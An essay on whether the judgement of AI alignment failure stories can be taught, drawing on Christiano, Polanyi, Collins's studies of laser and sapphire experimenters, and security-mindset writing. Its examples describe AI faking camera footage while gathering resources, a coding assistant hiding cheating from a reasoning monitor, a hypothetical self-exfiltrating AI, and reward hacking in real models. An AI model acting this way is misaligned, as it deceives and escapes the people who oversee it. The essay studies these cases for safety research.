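# Teaching the judgement of AI failure stories through apprenticeship, exercises and writing

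## Failure stories, and the skill of judging which ones matter

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The field exists because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They train a neural network on large amounts of data, score its outputs and adjust it towards higher scores, and the resulting system can behave in ways they neither wanted nor foresaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a misaligned system as one with a propensity to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from advanced AI, uses a narrower definition, under which a system is misaligned when it causes harm against its developer's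 intent and, in a broad sense, knows that it is doing so. If an AI burns out a power line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, the paper classes that as a mistake, which it treats as a separate problem.

One source of misalignment is a bad score. Developers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it, and a system may find a shortcut that earns the reward without achieving the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. In Boat Race, a small grid game from 2017, an agent should sail laps of a circuit, and it earns points for stepping on arrow tiles along the way. When Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the game to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the model ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile, collecting points without moving around the circuit. Reinforcement learning, which trains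 a model by trial and reward, seems to increase reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling models from the company DeepSeek and found substantially more reward hacking in the one with that extra training.

An AI system can also go wrong when its score is fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

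Alignment remains an open scientific problem. People propose methods, then they and others ask how each method could go wrong. A failure story is a concrete account of how a given alignment proposal could lead to a badly misaligned AI system. This use of the term follows Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who described his research methodology in a 2021 essay. He worried about an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it, and he wanted a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in such an AI. A story is plausible in this sense if someone can fill in its details without contradicting anything known about the world, even if it is unlikely. One plausible story is enough for Christiano to give up on a proposal as it stands and look for a better one.

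### The faked camera feed

Christiano's first example starts from a proposal that sounds sensible. An AI watches the world through cameras and acts by sending commands to motors. Its developers train a generative model to predict what the cameras would show after a given sequence of actions. People rate these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. In use, the AI searches for the plan whose predicted video would earn the highest rating, so human judgement guides the choice of plan before the AI acts.

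The failure story begins with a generative model that has learned more about the world than the raters know. Some of the plans open to the AI acquire influence in ways the model can predict but no human viewer could spot. With enough influence, a plan can tamper with the cameras so that they show a fiction, which can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about. The search selects for the highest rating, so it settles on a plan that quietly gathers resources and fakes the footage. This doesn't require malice, because the search is doing what its developers built it to do.

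Christiano thought this failure fairly likely in the long run, though far from certain. The odds hardly mattered for his purposes, because he could see no contradiction between the story and what he knew of the world. He suggested looking harder for one by adding detail about how the plan gets past people, why corrupt footage would raise the score, and how training works. The plan might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The developers might want a design for a new computing cluster, and the AI might corrupt the benchmarks that estimate the cluster's performance. In training, the developers might spend a tenth of their budget on having people rate the plans that the current planner produces. That last detail makes the story harder to defend, because regular ratings give people repeated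 chances to catch an early, clumsy fake, and the storyteller has to explain why they don't.

It is awkward to ask a human to describe a plan that no human could understand. One reader of the essay got around this by lowering the intelligence of both the AI and its supervisors. In this version, dim goblins supervise an AI of human intelligence that assembles furniture, and they rate it on how much finished furniture they see. The goblins lose track of objects that leave their view, so the AI switches off its camera eyes, drags in furniture from the office next door, and gets a high rating as if it had made it. In the retelling, the storyteller has to name exactly what the raters cannot follow, which the original does not specify.

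Adding detail sometimes rules a story out. Another of Christiano's stories was about a method that looks for models of the world that people can understand. In it, the AI learns to simulate the world atom by atom and reads its predictions directly from the simulated computer, without ever learning how atoms relate to anything people care about. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to contain the computer running it. But a model in terms that are merely stranger or lower-level than human ones causes the same problem, and Christiano could find no contradiction in that version.

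### What "matters" can mean

Besides coherence, a researcher who calls a failure story important may have its probability in mind, and people disagree about how much probability should count. Shah and colleagues prioritize risks where they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and defer more speculative ones. They also assume that AI capabilities will not advance in one large jump, which lets them plan for the next few generations of systems instead of for arbitrarily powerful ones. Christiano could therefore reject a proposal because of a story about a vastly superhuman planner, while DeepMind set the same story aside for later, even if both agreed on every fact about it.

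Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, tried to work out when the odds of a failure matter. If a misaligned AI is searching for a gap in its safeguards, a rare gap is about as bad as a common one because a capable system is looking for it, so "that's far-fetched" is a poor reply. The training process, however, does not search for dangerous networks. If some of the networks it could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are. If half of them were aligned, the odds of getting an aligned one would be about even. Shlegeris thinks that alignment researchers often confuse these two cases, and admits that he did so himself until just before he wrote the essay. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that the distinction is harder to apply than to state.

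A story can also matter because of how many methods it defeats. One obvious repair to the camera proposal is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Christiano answered with a story in which every method of this kind fails. In it, the AI learns about events that no camera shows, through a process of model-finding too large to divide into pieces for assistants to check. If that story holds up, refining one of these methods will not help.

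But a story that fits every conceivable proposal is easy to write and gives nobody a reason to change any of them. Rohin Shah, the first-named author of the DeepMind plan, pointed out in a discussion of the essay that one could write a story against anything: the designers overlooked some circumstance, the AI learned a rule that fails in that circumstance, the circumstance came up, and disaster followed. Such a story contradicts nothing known about the world. Christiano replied that he more or less starts there, and then tries to say what it is about the rule and the circumstance that leads to catastrophe.

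### Two stories about one proposal

In an invented example, a company wants a coding assistant that does not cheat on its tests. It makes the assistant write out its reasoning, and a second AI, the monitor, reads it and flags any sign of cheating. Training lowers the score of every flagged run.

In the escape story, the assistant comes to resent its restrictions, finds an unknown flaw in the company's network, copies itself to servers abroad and shuts down power grids until people meet its demands.

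In the clean-record story, cheating still raises the assistant's test scores, and the monitor catches it only when the assistant writes about it. Training therefore favours runs in which the assistant cheats and leaves the cheating out of its written reasoning. The number of flags gradually falls to zero. The company takes this as a sign of success and gives the assistant access to its live systems.

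A novice might rank the escape story first, since the stakes are enormous and it reads like a disaster. An expert would probably ask which part of the proposal produces the escape, and find none. The monitor plays no role, nothing in the proposal explains the resentment, and the same ending could be added to any proposal. Each step of the clean-record story follows from the company's training set-up, and the same failure could occur in any scheme that uses its detector of bad behaviour as a training signal. Published work also gives this story some support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, methods that penalise attempts to evade oversight can produce outputs that evade the monitoring instead, and Shah and colleagues suggest keeping monitors out of the training signal for much the same reason.

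A dramatic story can also rank high if it has a mechanism, so "prefer the dull story" is the wrong rule to draw from this. Suppose somebody adds to the escape story that many of the assistant's training tasks reward keeping a program running, that shutdown stops the program, and that other tasks have given the assistant plenty of practice at getting round access controls. An expert might then move the story a long way up the list because the escape now has a mechanism, while a novice who had memorised the rule would leave it at the bottom.

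### Why a learner seldom finds out

People who judge failure stories may never learn whether they were right, because so many of the stories concern systems that nobody has built. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": work to prevent severe harms has to start before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute argues that the most informative test of an alignment method would be to deploy a superhuman system and see whether catastrophe follows, which nobody can responsibly do. Safer tests, such as asking whether a piece of research looks good to human evaluators, may not show whether the method works.

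In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) compares fields by how people in them tell good work from bad. Some researchers can check whether a measured score improves, and those in the ordinary sciences can use experiments and proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and part of alignment, people have to rely on "just thinking about it", and he thinks humanity's record of reaching agreement that way is much weaker. Judging a failure story on paper is conceptual research in this sense.

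Still, Carlsmith regards a lot of alignment research as ordinary science, and experimenters have begun to test failure stories that were once pure speculation. In one experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no more likely to be correct. As in the camera example, this supports the idea that evaluators reward whatever looks right. The experiment did not test whether AI systems would secretly gather influence.

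*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested an old worry, that cheating in training might teach a model to pursue reward by any means available. The researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, the model then took seriously harmful, unauthorised actions to raise its score, including cyberattacks that its earlier version never attempted. Yet it appeared aligned wherever there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation. A learner who had backed the worry was therefore partly right. There is less evidence for the more extreme stories. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that studies have not shown lasting malign objectives in deployed frontier models, though they have shown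 harmful actions of a kind that people associate with that risk.

People can draw the wrong lesson even from a finished experiment. Çağatan and Zhao ran another of the 2017 games, which tests whether an agent avoids interruption, and the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked straight into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the object up. Anyone who had predicted safe behaviour and checked only the score would have wrongly concluded that they had judged the model well.

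### A standard that nobody has pinned down

Christiano admits that his problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", because it doesn't specify what makes a story plausible or which facts about the world a proposal may rely on. He compares himself to a theorist studying algorithms, who also starts with a vague hard case but can, if pressed, write down every point and line of the graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, whereas nobody can write down a whole world. He takes some comfort from the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions.

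For now, the method depends on discretion. Christiano told Shah that he lets himself push for more detail in any direction, but only a limited number of times before he has to concede that a story seems plausible enough. Shah replied that he did not think he could reproduce this part yet, adding that he was commenting on his own abilities and not judging the method. He had this difficulty even though he was an experienced researcher, had the essay and its worked examples in front of him, and could put questions to its author.

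He may have lacked practice. Christiano thinks that theorists learn to handle vague cases by repeatedly making them precise until they develop a feel for it, and that people can learn to handle failure stories the same way. If so, the right exercises might teach the skill. Or the skill may be closer to what philosophers call tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Can essays, exercises and explanation teach someone to judge failure stories, or does a newcomer learn this only by working beside someone who already can?

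## Tacit knowledge in Polanyi and in Collins's study of laser builders

Alignment researchers already use the term "tacit knowledge". *Tacit Knowledge*, a one-sentence entry on the Alignment Forum, where many of them publish, defines it as knowledge that people can't properly transmit by verbal or written instruction, such as the ability to assess a startup. If judging failure stories is tacit in that sense, nobody can properly teach it with an essay. The two people who did most to develop the idea had more complicated views. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, thought a teacher could say a good deal about a skill, though never all of it. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, found that scientists could have said much of what they failed to pass on.

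### Knowing more than one can tell

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi argued that even the exact sciences rest on skills that scientists can't fully put into words. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's usual example was cycling. He pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that someone can ride perfectly well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. The rider must know how to perform the small muscular acts that make up cycling, but can't say what they are.

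Polanyi explained this with two kinds of awareness. People have focal awareness of what they are attending to and subsidiary awareness of what they rely on to attend to it. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat. Someone blindfolded who is learning to feel their way with a stick first notices it jerking against their hand, but with practice they feel the objects at its tip. Nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. If the batsman looks at his bat, he misses the ball, and if someone says "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, the word stops meaning anything. So an expert who tries to describe what they rely on has to stop relying on it for the moment.

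Subsidiary awareness can be conscious or unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of their own body, though they couldn't state the principles that keep them upright. Polanyi cited an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock after seeing those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. This should worry anyone who plans to learn a skill by interviewing experts, because an expert may judge well but give sincere, false reasons.

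Polanyi extended the account from bodily skills to recognition, which is closer to judging a failure story. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but any description they gave would fit millions of others. When interrogators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, he hesitated. He recognised Gold only from a film of him walking about. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but can't use them until they have learned to apply them at the bedside. Polanyi called this kind of evaluative skill connoisseurship. According to Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, it ranges from assessing wine to reading an X-ray. In *Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi claimed that seeing an object and discovering a scientific theory involve the same act of putting clues together.

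A critical reading of Polanyi, *tacit knowledge* (2020), separates two arguments in his work. The first concerns the limits of representation, with the example of a surgeon's grasp of how the organs lie in the body. The second, which the essay treats as fundamental, concerns what people do when they recognise something. Only the second applies here, because a failure story is already in words, but a newcomer can't yet recognise which stories are serious.

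Polanyi noted that a teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by working out what the teacher means. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell them. An apprentice who watches a master and copies the whole performance also copies parts that the master has never noticed, so Polanyi held, in a passage that Gulick quotes, that the apprentice picks up rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". In the fuller passage, given in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi says that the apprentice has to trust the master and, to that extent, imitate him uncritically. Such an apprentice will presumably pick up the master's bad habits along with the good ones, without either of them noticing.

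Polanyi thought explanation had some use. He called the rules of an art maxims and wrote, in a passage that *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) reproduces, that they can guide only someone who can integrate them into a practical knowledge of the art. He also allowed that studying the separate movements in a skill can help in training, and that taking apart something we recognise deepens our understanding of it, provided we put it back together afterwards. On this view, an essay about judging failure stories could help readers who have already tried to judge some, but would help others much less.

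### Seven laboratories and a laser

Polanyi argued mostly from familiar examples and other people's psychology experiments. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed a real piece of know-how as it spread between laboratories. He later recalled that he had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the first version, and that a referee told him it was his subject. So he doesn't seem to have set out to prove Polanyi right.

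The know-how was for building the TEA (Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure CO2) laser. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. The laser needs a uniform electrical discharge, but at higher pressure the discharge tends to break down into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this with pulses too short for an arc to build up. It sent them across the axis of the laser beam, which kept the voltage manageable. Origin had a working laser early in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

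In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. Two were government laboratories, which he calls Grimbledon (a defence laboratory) and Whitehall. The other five were university departments, which he calls Seawich, Baird (in Scotland), A, B and C. He toured the laboratories and interviewed people at each, and later interviewed people at the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

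Most of the British physicists had first heard of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. A more detailed journal article followed some months later, and papers citing it then came out at about thirteen a quarter. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one did so through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a laboratory that had already succeeded. Collins also twice heard of people who had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

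In an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what a builder could learn by visiting another laboratory. The laser had a big, heavy capacitor, and the circuit diagram was correct but didn't give the length of the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the lead would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Someone who had seen another laboratory's laser would build an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

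Visits did not guarantee success, partly because the hosts did not understand their own machines. One scientist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. For one design, the source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both worked perfectly. In this case personal contact had passed on a false belief about how precise the electrodes had to be, and Collins reckoned that conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

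Some of the silence was deliberate. A member of Origin said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". University groups worried that better-equipped rivals would take their ideas, so some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. This looked open but revealed little, because the visitors didn't know what to ask. Grimbledon was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from them, and it became the main British source.

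Collins's study has limits as evidence. He chose the laser because he thought it "untypically suitable" for illustrating his thesis. It was new, so few people had learned the relevant tricks in their training, and much of the know-how was embodied in visible objects. He also allowed that someone might reinvent the laser without help. Nearly all the links he mapped between laboratories grew out of earlier dealings or personal acquaintance, so the people who received help may also have been the people best placed to use it.

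The biggest gap in applying Collins's study to judging failure stories is that he studied people who build things. He argued that theorists also depend on tacit knowledge, but admitted that he did not know how to observe it directly. Other researchers' surveys had suggested that theorists are not conscious of learning much outside formal channels. Collins replied that people can depend on a source without being aware of it. That is true, but he still lacked the kind of evidence for his claim about theorists that he had for laser builders.

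### Pork fat and patience

Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), shows in more detail what passes between people who work side by side. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. A team at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky had claimed for about 20 years to have measured values of up to 400 million in sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to repeat this, but none succeeded until the summer of 1999.

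To make the measurement, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing and records how the ringing fades. This is difficult because energy leaks out through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and every leak lowers the result.

In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but they got no high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions, without success. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. They went on trusting him. He came back in 1999 with another piece, and after some 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, they finally got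 the high reading. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins used the case to sort out why knowledge fails to pass from an expert to a learner, and he listed five reasons:

- **Concealed knowledge:** the expert keeps the tricks of the trade secret, or the journal has no room for them.
- **Mismatched salience:** expert and learner attend to different variables, so the expert doesn't realise that something needs saying and the learner doesn't know to ask.
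- **Ostensive knowledge:** words and pictures aren't enough, and the expert has to point, demonstrate or let the learner feel.
- **Unrecognised knowledge:** the expert does something a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing.
- **Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge:** people can do something, such as form acceptable phrases in their native language, without knowing how they do it. Collins left open whether science will ever be able to explain such abilities.

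Several of the Glasgow group's lessons could each be stated in a sentence. Checkhov hung his crystals on very short threads, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. On exploratory runs he pumped for about half as long as they did, and he saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. Collins classed both lessons as cases of concealment or mismatched salience. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues included a diagram with a short thread, but a reader could easily assume the drawing was only schematic.

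Other lessons were harder to write down. The same book mentioned that a film of fat, such as pork fat, between the thread and the crystal was important, but words can't specify exactly how much is needed. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied the ear method and found that only some of them had the right skin for it. One of them could tell from the band of grease on the crystal that there was slightly too little, a small example of what Polanyi calls connoisseurship. The group's leader said that the main thing they learned was patience. They used to accept a value after a morning of similar results, while Checkhov kept making tiny adjustments for days before he accepted one.

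Collins found nothing in this case that belonged to his last category, because the two groups already shared a broad scientific language. As a written remedy, he also proposed that experimenters report how hard a result was to get, for instance how many months and runs it first took and how many runs a new sample takes now. A reader who knows this can tell whether repeated failures are normal or a reason to give up. Alignment researchers could do something similar with little effort by reporting how many failure stories they tried and dropped before the one they published.

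### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because they are hiding it, don't know the other person lacks it, or have never noticed they have it. The length of the capacitor lead is an example. To teach it, somebody has to find out what is missing, ask, and write down the answer.

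Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person holds in their body and brain. A physicist can write a formula for balancing on a bicycle, but a rider can't apply it fast enough to stay upright. Collins argued that if everything happened slowly enough, a beginner could steer by the formula. The obstacle is therefore the human body, and the remedy is practice with a teacher who can correct mistakes.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by living in that community. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic tacit knowledge, but riding in city traffic also takes a sense of what other road users expect, which differs between places and changes over time. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins compares the people in a society to connected neurons in a brain and describes individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge that society holds. Collins also thinks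 machines lack this collective knowledge. A teacher can't hand it over in a finished form, so the learner has to join the group and stay in touch with it.

Taber doubts both the parasite comparison and the idea that knowledge can belong to a society rather than to its members. He also gives the craft knowledge that laboratories pass on by exchanging people as an example of collective tacit knowledge. The sapphire study doesn't fit that well, because most of what Checkhov brought to Glasgow was relational, with some somatic skill in handling thread and grease. A learner may need to spend weeks beside an expert to pick up things the expert could have explained in an afternoon, if either had known what needed explaining.

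### Which kind is the judging of failure stories?

Buck Shlegeris's essay on worst-case thinking supports the relational answer. He had been confusing cases where the odds of a failure matter with cases where they don't, and once he noticed the difference, he could explain it in a few paragraphs. Experienced researchers may use many more such distinctions without having spelled them out. If so, the best person to draw them out might be a persistent outsider. Collins makes a similar point about anthropologists, who as visitors can notice what the members of a culture take for granted and can't describe. The evidence against the relational answer is the exchange in which Rohin Shah questioned Paul Christiano about his method and still didn't think he could reproduce part of it. But that was a single written exchange, whereas the physicists in Glasgow needed a week in Moscow and two week-long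 visits from Checkhov.

"Somatic" tacit knowledge involves the brain as well as the muscles, so it includes skills people use at a desk. A doctor who has seen thousands of X-rays notices a shadow before they can say what is wrong, and an alignment researcher who has seen hundreds of proposals fail may notice a weak step in the same way. This fits Christiano's view that theorists get their feel for vague cases through practice. If so, learners would need many examples and someone to mark their answers. Medical students have an advantage over people learning alignment, because an operation or a post-mortem often reveals whether the diagnosis was right.

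Judging failure stories may depend on collective knowledge. Christiano stops asking for detail when a story seems plausible enough, and that standard may depend on what other researchers would accept. Groups also differ in what they worry about, as Google DeepMind and Christiano do over arbitrarily powerful systems. Someone who learned to rank stories in one group might therefore rank them badly by another group's standards. The rankings also change as experiments come in, so a written guide would go out of date. However, DeepMind has published its assumptions, so some of what seems to require belonging to a group may only require background reading.

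The skill probably draws on all three, but the relational answer is worth trying first because it is the easiest to test. Someone can interview experienced researchers about particular stories, write down what they say, and see whether newcomers who read it judge new stories differently. If the newcomers don't improve, that won't prove the rest is unteachable, because the interviewer may have asked about the wrong things.

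### Does anything pass from master to apprentice?

In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), the philosopher Stephen Turner argued against the idea that when a learner comes to perform like their teacher, a hidden rule or shared practice has passed between them. An observer sees only the performances, and quite different habits can produce the same performance. Each person forms their own habits from their own history of examples and corrections. Turner doubted that there was any way for a hidden rule or practice to be reproduced in the learner. If he is right, Polanyi's apprentice develops their own habits, which get results similar to the master's, rather than absorbing the master's hidden rules.

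The laser builders give some support to this. One laboratory filed its electrodes and another cut up a banister rail, and both lasers worked. It hardly matters for a laser whether the two groups had the same tacit knowledge, but it could matter a lot for judging failure stories. A newcomer might agree with their mentor about every proposal they have discussed, then disagree completely about a new kind of AI system, because the two had been relying on different features of the stories.

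The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray made a different criticism in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000). They argued that people call knowledge tacit far too readily, and that much of it is knowledge nobody has found worth writing down, given the costs and benefits. They also pointed out that a group may work from a manual its members know so well that they never open it. An outsider who sees no manual wrongly concludes that the knowledge is tacit.

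According to Collins, scientists wrote the early laser papers mainly to claim the discovery, so they had little reason to help readers build a laser. By 1974 an unusually detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would turn out.

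The economists' argument is weaker against Collins's algebra example. A teacher can tell a class to "change side, change sign" when solving an equation, but the pupils must already know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, keeps its value within one equation, and may stand for something else in the next. If someone tried to write all these rules down, the list would come to resemble a record of every use of *x* ever made, and a pupil still couldn't work out from it what to do with the next one. Spending more money would make the list longer, but the reader would still need some understanding that isn't on it.

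Both sides can be right about different parts of the same skill. The economics do seem relevant to failure stories, because the field is small and changes quickly, and the people who could write a manual are usually busy with research. So the lack of a good manual is weak evidence that nobody could write one.

### A laser either works or it doesn't

Collins chose the laser partly because success was so easy to recognise. By checking whether the beam came on, he could tell which laboratories had learned the technique and which visits had been useful. Physicists could use the same test to decide who was worth visiting.

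The sapphire measurement was nearly as convenient. Collins explains that almost every mistake drains energy from the crystal and makes the reading too low, so nobody is likely to get a very high one by accident. He contrasts this with experiments on telepathy, where information can leak to the subject in many ways and carelessness produces a positive result. Failure stories are more like the telepathy experiments. A storyteller who skips a step can easily end up with a frightening story, and it takes care to find the contradiction that rules it out.

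Elsewhere Collins describes the experimenters' regress, which arises when scientists disagree about the right result. To know whether an experiment was done well, they would check whether it gave the correct result, but to know the correct result they need a well-done experiment. Pinch (2013) finds a tension between the realism in Collins's work on tacit knowledge and the constructivism of the regress, and questions some of Collins's examples. The tension appears in alignment. If researchers disagree about which failure stories matter, they can't settle it by asking the people with good judgement, because they would pick different people.

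The Glasgow physicists trusted Checkhov through months of failure, even after he had given them the wrong piece of sapphire, and in the end their measurement showed that they were right to. A newcomer may trust an alignment mentor just as firmly and for similar reasons, such as the mentor's evident care and quick insight. But if the mentor's stories are about systems that nobody will build for years, the newcomer could absorb a mistaken sense of what matters and never get a result that exposes it.

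Researchers can test a few failure stories on existing models, as Qi, Wright and colleagues did when they trained a model in environments that rewarded cheating. Other stories can be ruled out by reasoning alone. Christiano's story about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, for example, contained a contradiction that anyone who follows the argument can see. Where neither check is available, a teacher can still measure whether a learner's rankings have moved towards an expert's. That would show that the teaching had an effect, but the learner and the expert could agree completely and both be wrong.

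## Two dialogues and a university course on the security mindset

Computer security has a similar teaching problem. Security engineers look for ways a design could fail. The best of them seem to do it by instinct, and some doubt that anyone can teach it. But they can often test a suspected flaw on the real program the same day, so their teachers can check a student's answer against the result. This makes security the field most likely to have good evidence that teaching this kind of judgement works.

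The usual name for the habit comes from Bruce Schneier, a security professional. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he observed that engineers think about how to make things work, while people like him think about how to make them fail. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. He speculated that it is far easier to teach someone a specialist subject, such as cryptography or safecracking, than to teach them to see the world this way.

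### A car for anyone who knew the name

Schneier was interested in a course that tried to teach the security mindset anyway. Tadayoshi Kohno, a professor at the University of Washington, encouraged the undergraduates in his computer security class to post security reviews of everyday things on a blog. They reviewed smart pill boxes, traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and dorm rooms.

One student had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. Most customers would have been pleased, but she asked whether anyone could drive away with a car by knowing the name of a customer whose car was in for service. In her post, she worked out how a thief might do it and whether it made sense for the dealership to be so lax.

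Schneier cited only the blog as the result of the course. The posts show that the students could find flaws in ordinary arrangements when their professor encouraged them to look, but not whether they could already do this when they enrolled or kept doing it after the course ended. People who choose a security class may already be unusually suspicious.

Schneier had some doubts about the student's analysis because he didn't know the dealership's liability or whether its insurance would cover a theft. He regarded those details as domain expertise, and cared more that she had noticed the problem and questioned it. So he separates noticing a possible failure from judging how serious it is, and considers the judging easier to teach. That may be right for car dealerships, where someone can look up how many cars go missing and what the insurance costs, but alignment researchers have no such figures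 for most of their failure stories. A course like Kohno's might teach newcomers to think of more failure stories and still leave them unable to tell which ones deserve attention.

### Seven keys, or no stored password

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, took up Schneier's term in two fictional dialogues in November 2017. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral tries to explain the mindset to Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Yudkowsky co-founded, published the dialogue.

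Coral begins by explaining why security is harder than ordinary debugging. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Someone who fed it a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might. Coral adds that the danger comes from something selecting for the strange inputs, more than from how clever the attacker is. Buck Shlegeris later made the same point about AI systems that search for gaps in their safeguards.

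Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Coral uses a password file to explain the difference.

An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read a file, so they hide it in a specially protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it too. Coral replies that the computer must then keep the decryption key somewhere, and the attacker may steal that as well. Amber could hide the key behind another key, and so on up to seven keys in seven places. If a thief had a one in ten chance of finding each key, and the chances were independent, the thief would get all seven only once in ten million attempts. But a bug that lets someone read two hidden parts of the disk, which may even be in the code that hides the fourth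 key, will probably let them read the others, so the real chance might not be far below one in ten.

Coral would rather store a one-way hash of each password than the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the two values. A thief who reads the file still has nothing that the login page will accept. The system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret, though Coral would still protect it in case the hash turns out to be weak.

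Her other example is real. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid might have thought of this attack and dismissed it as unlikely. Someone with the full security mindset would have noticed the assumption that replies went nowhere, and looked for a design that was safe wherever they went.

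The distinction also applies to the clean-record story, in which a coding assistant learns to cheat without writing about it. An ordinary paranoid might add a second monitor and a third. But if training penalises whatever any of them flags, it will favour cheating that gets past all three, much as one bug can expose all seven keys. Keeping the monitors out of the training signal removes the pressure to fool them, so the developers no longer have to assume that the monitors can withstand it.

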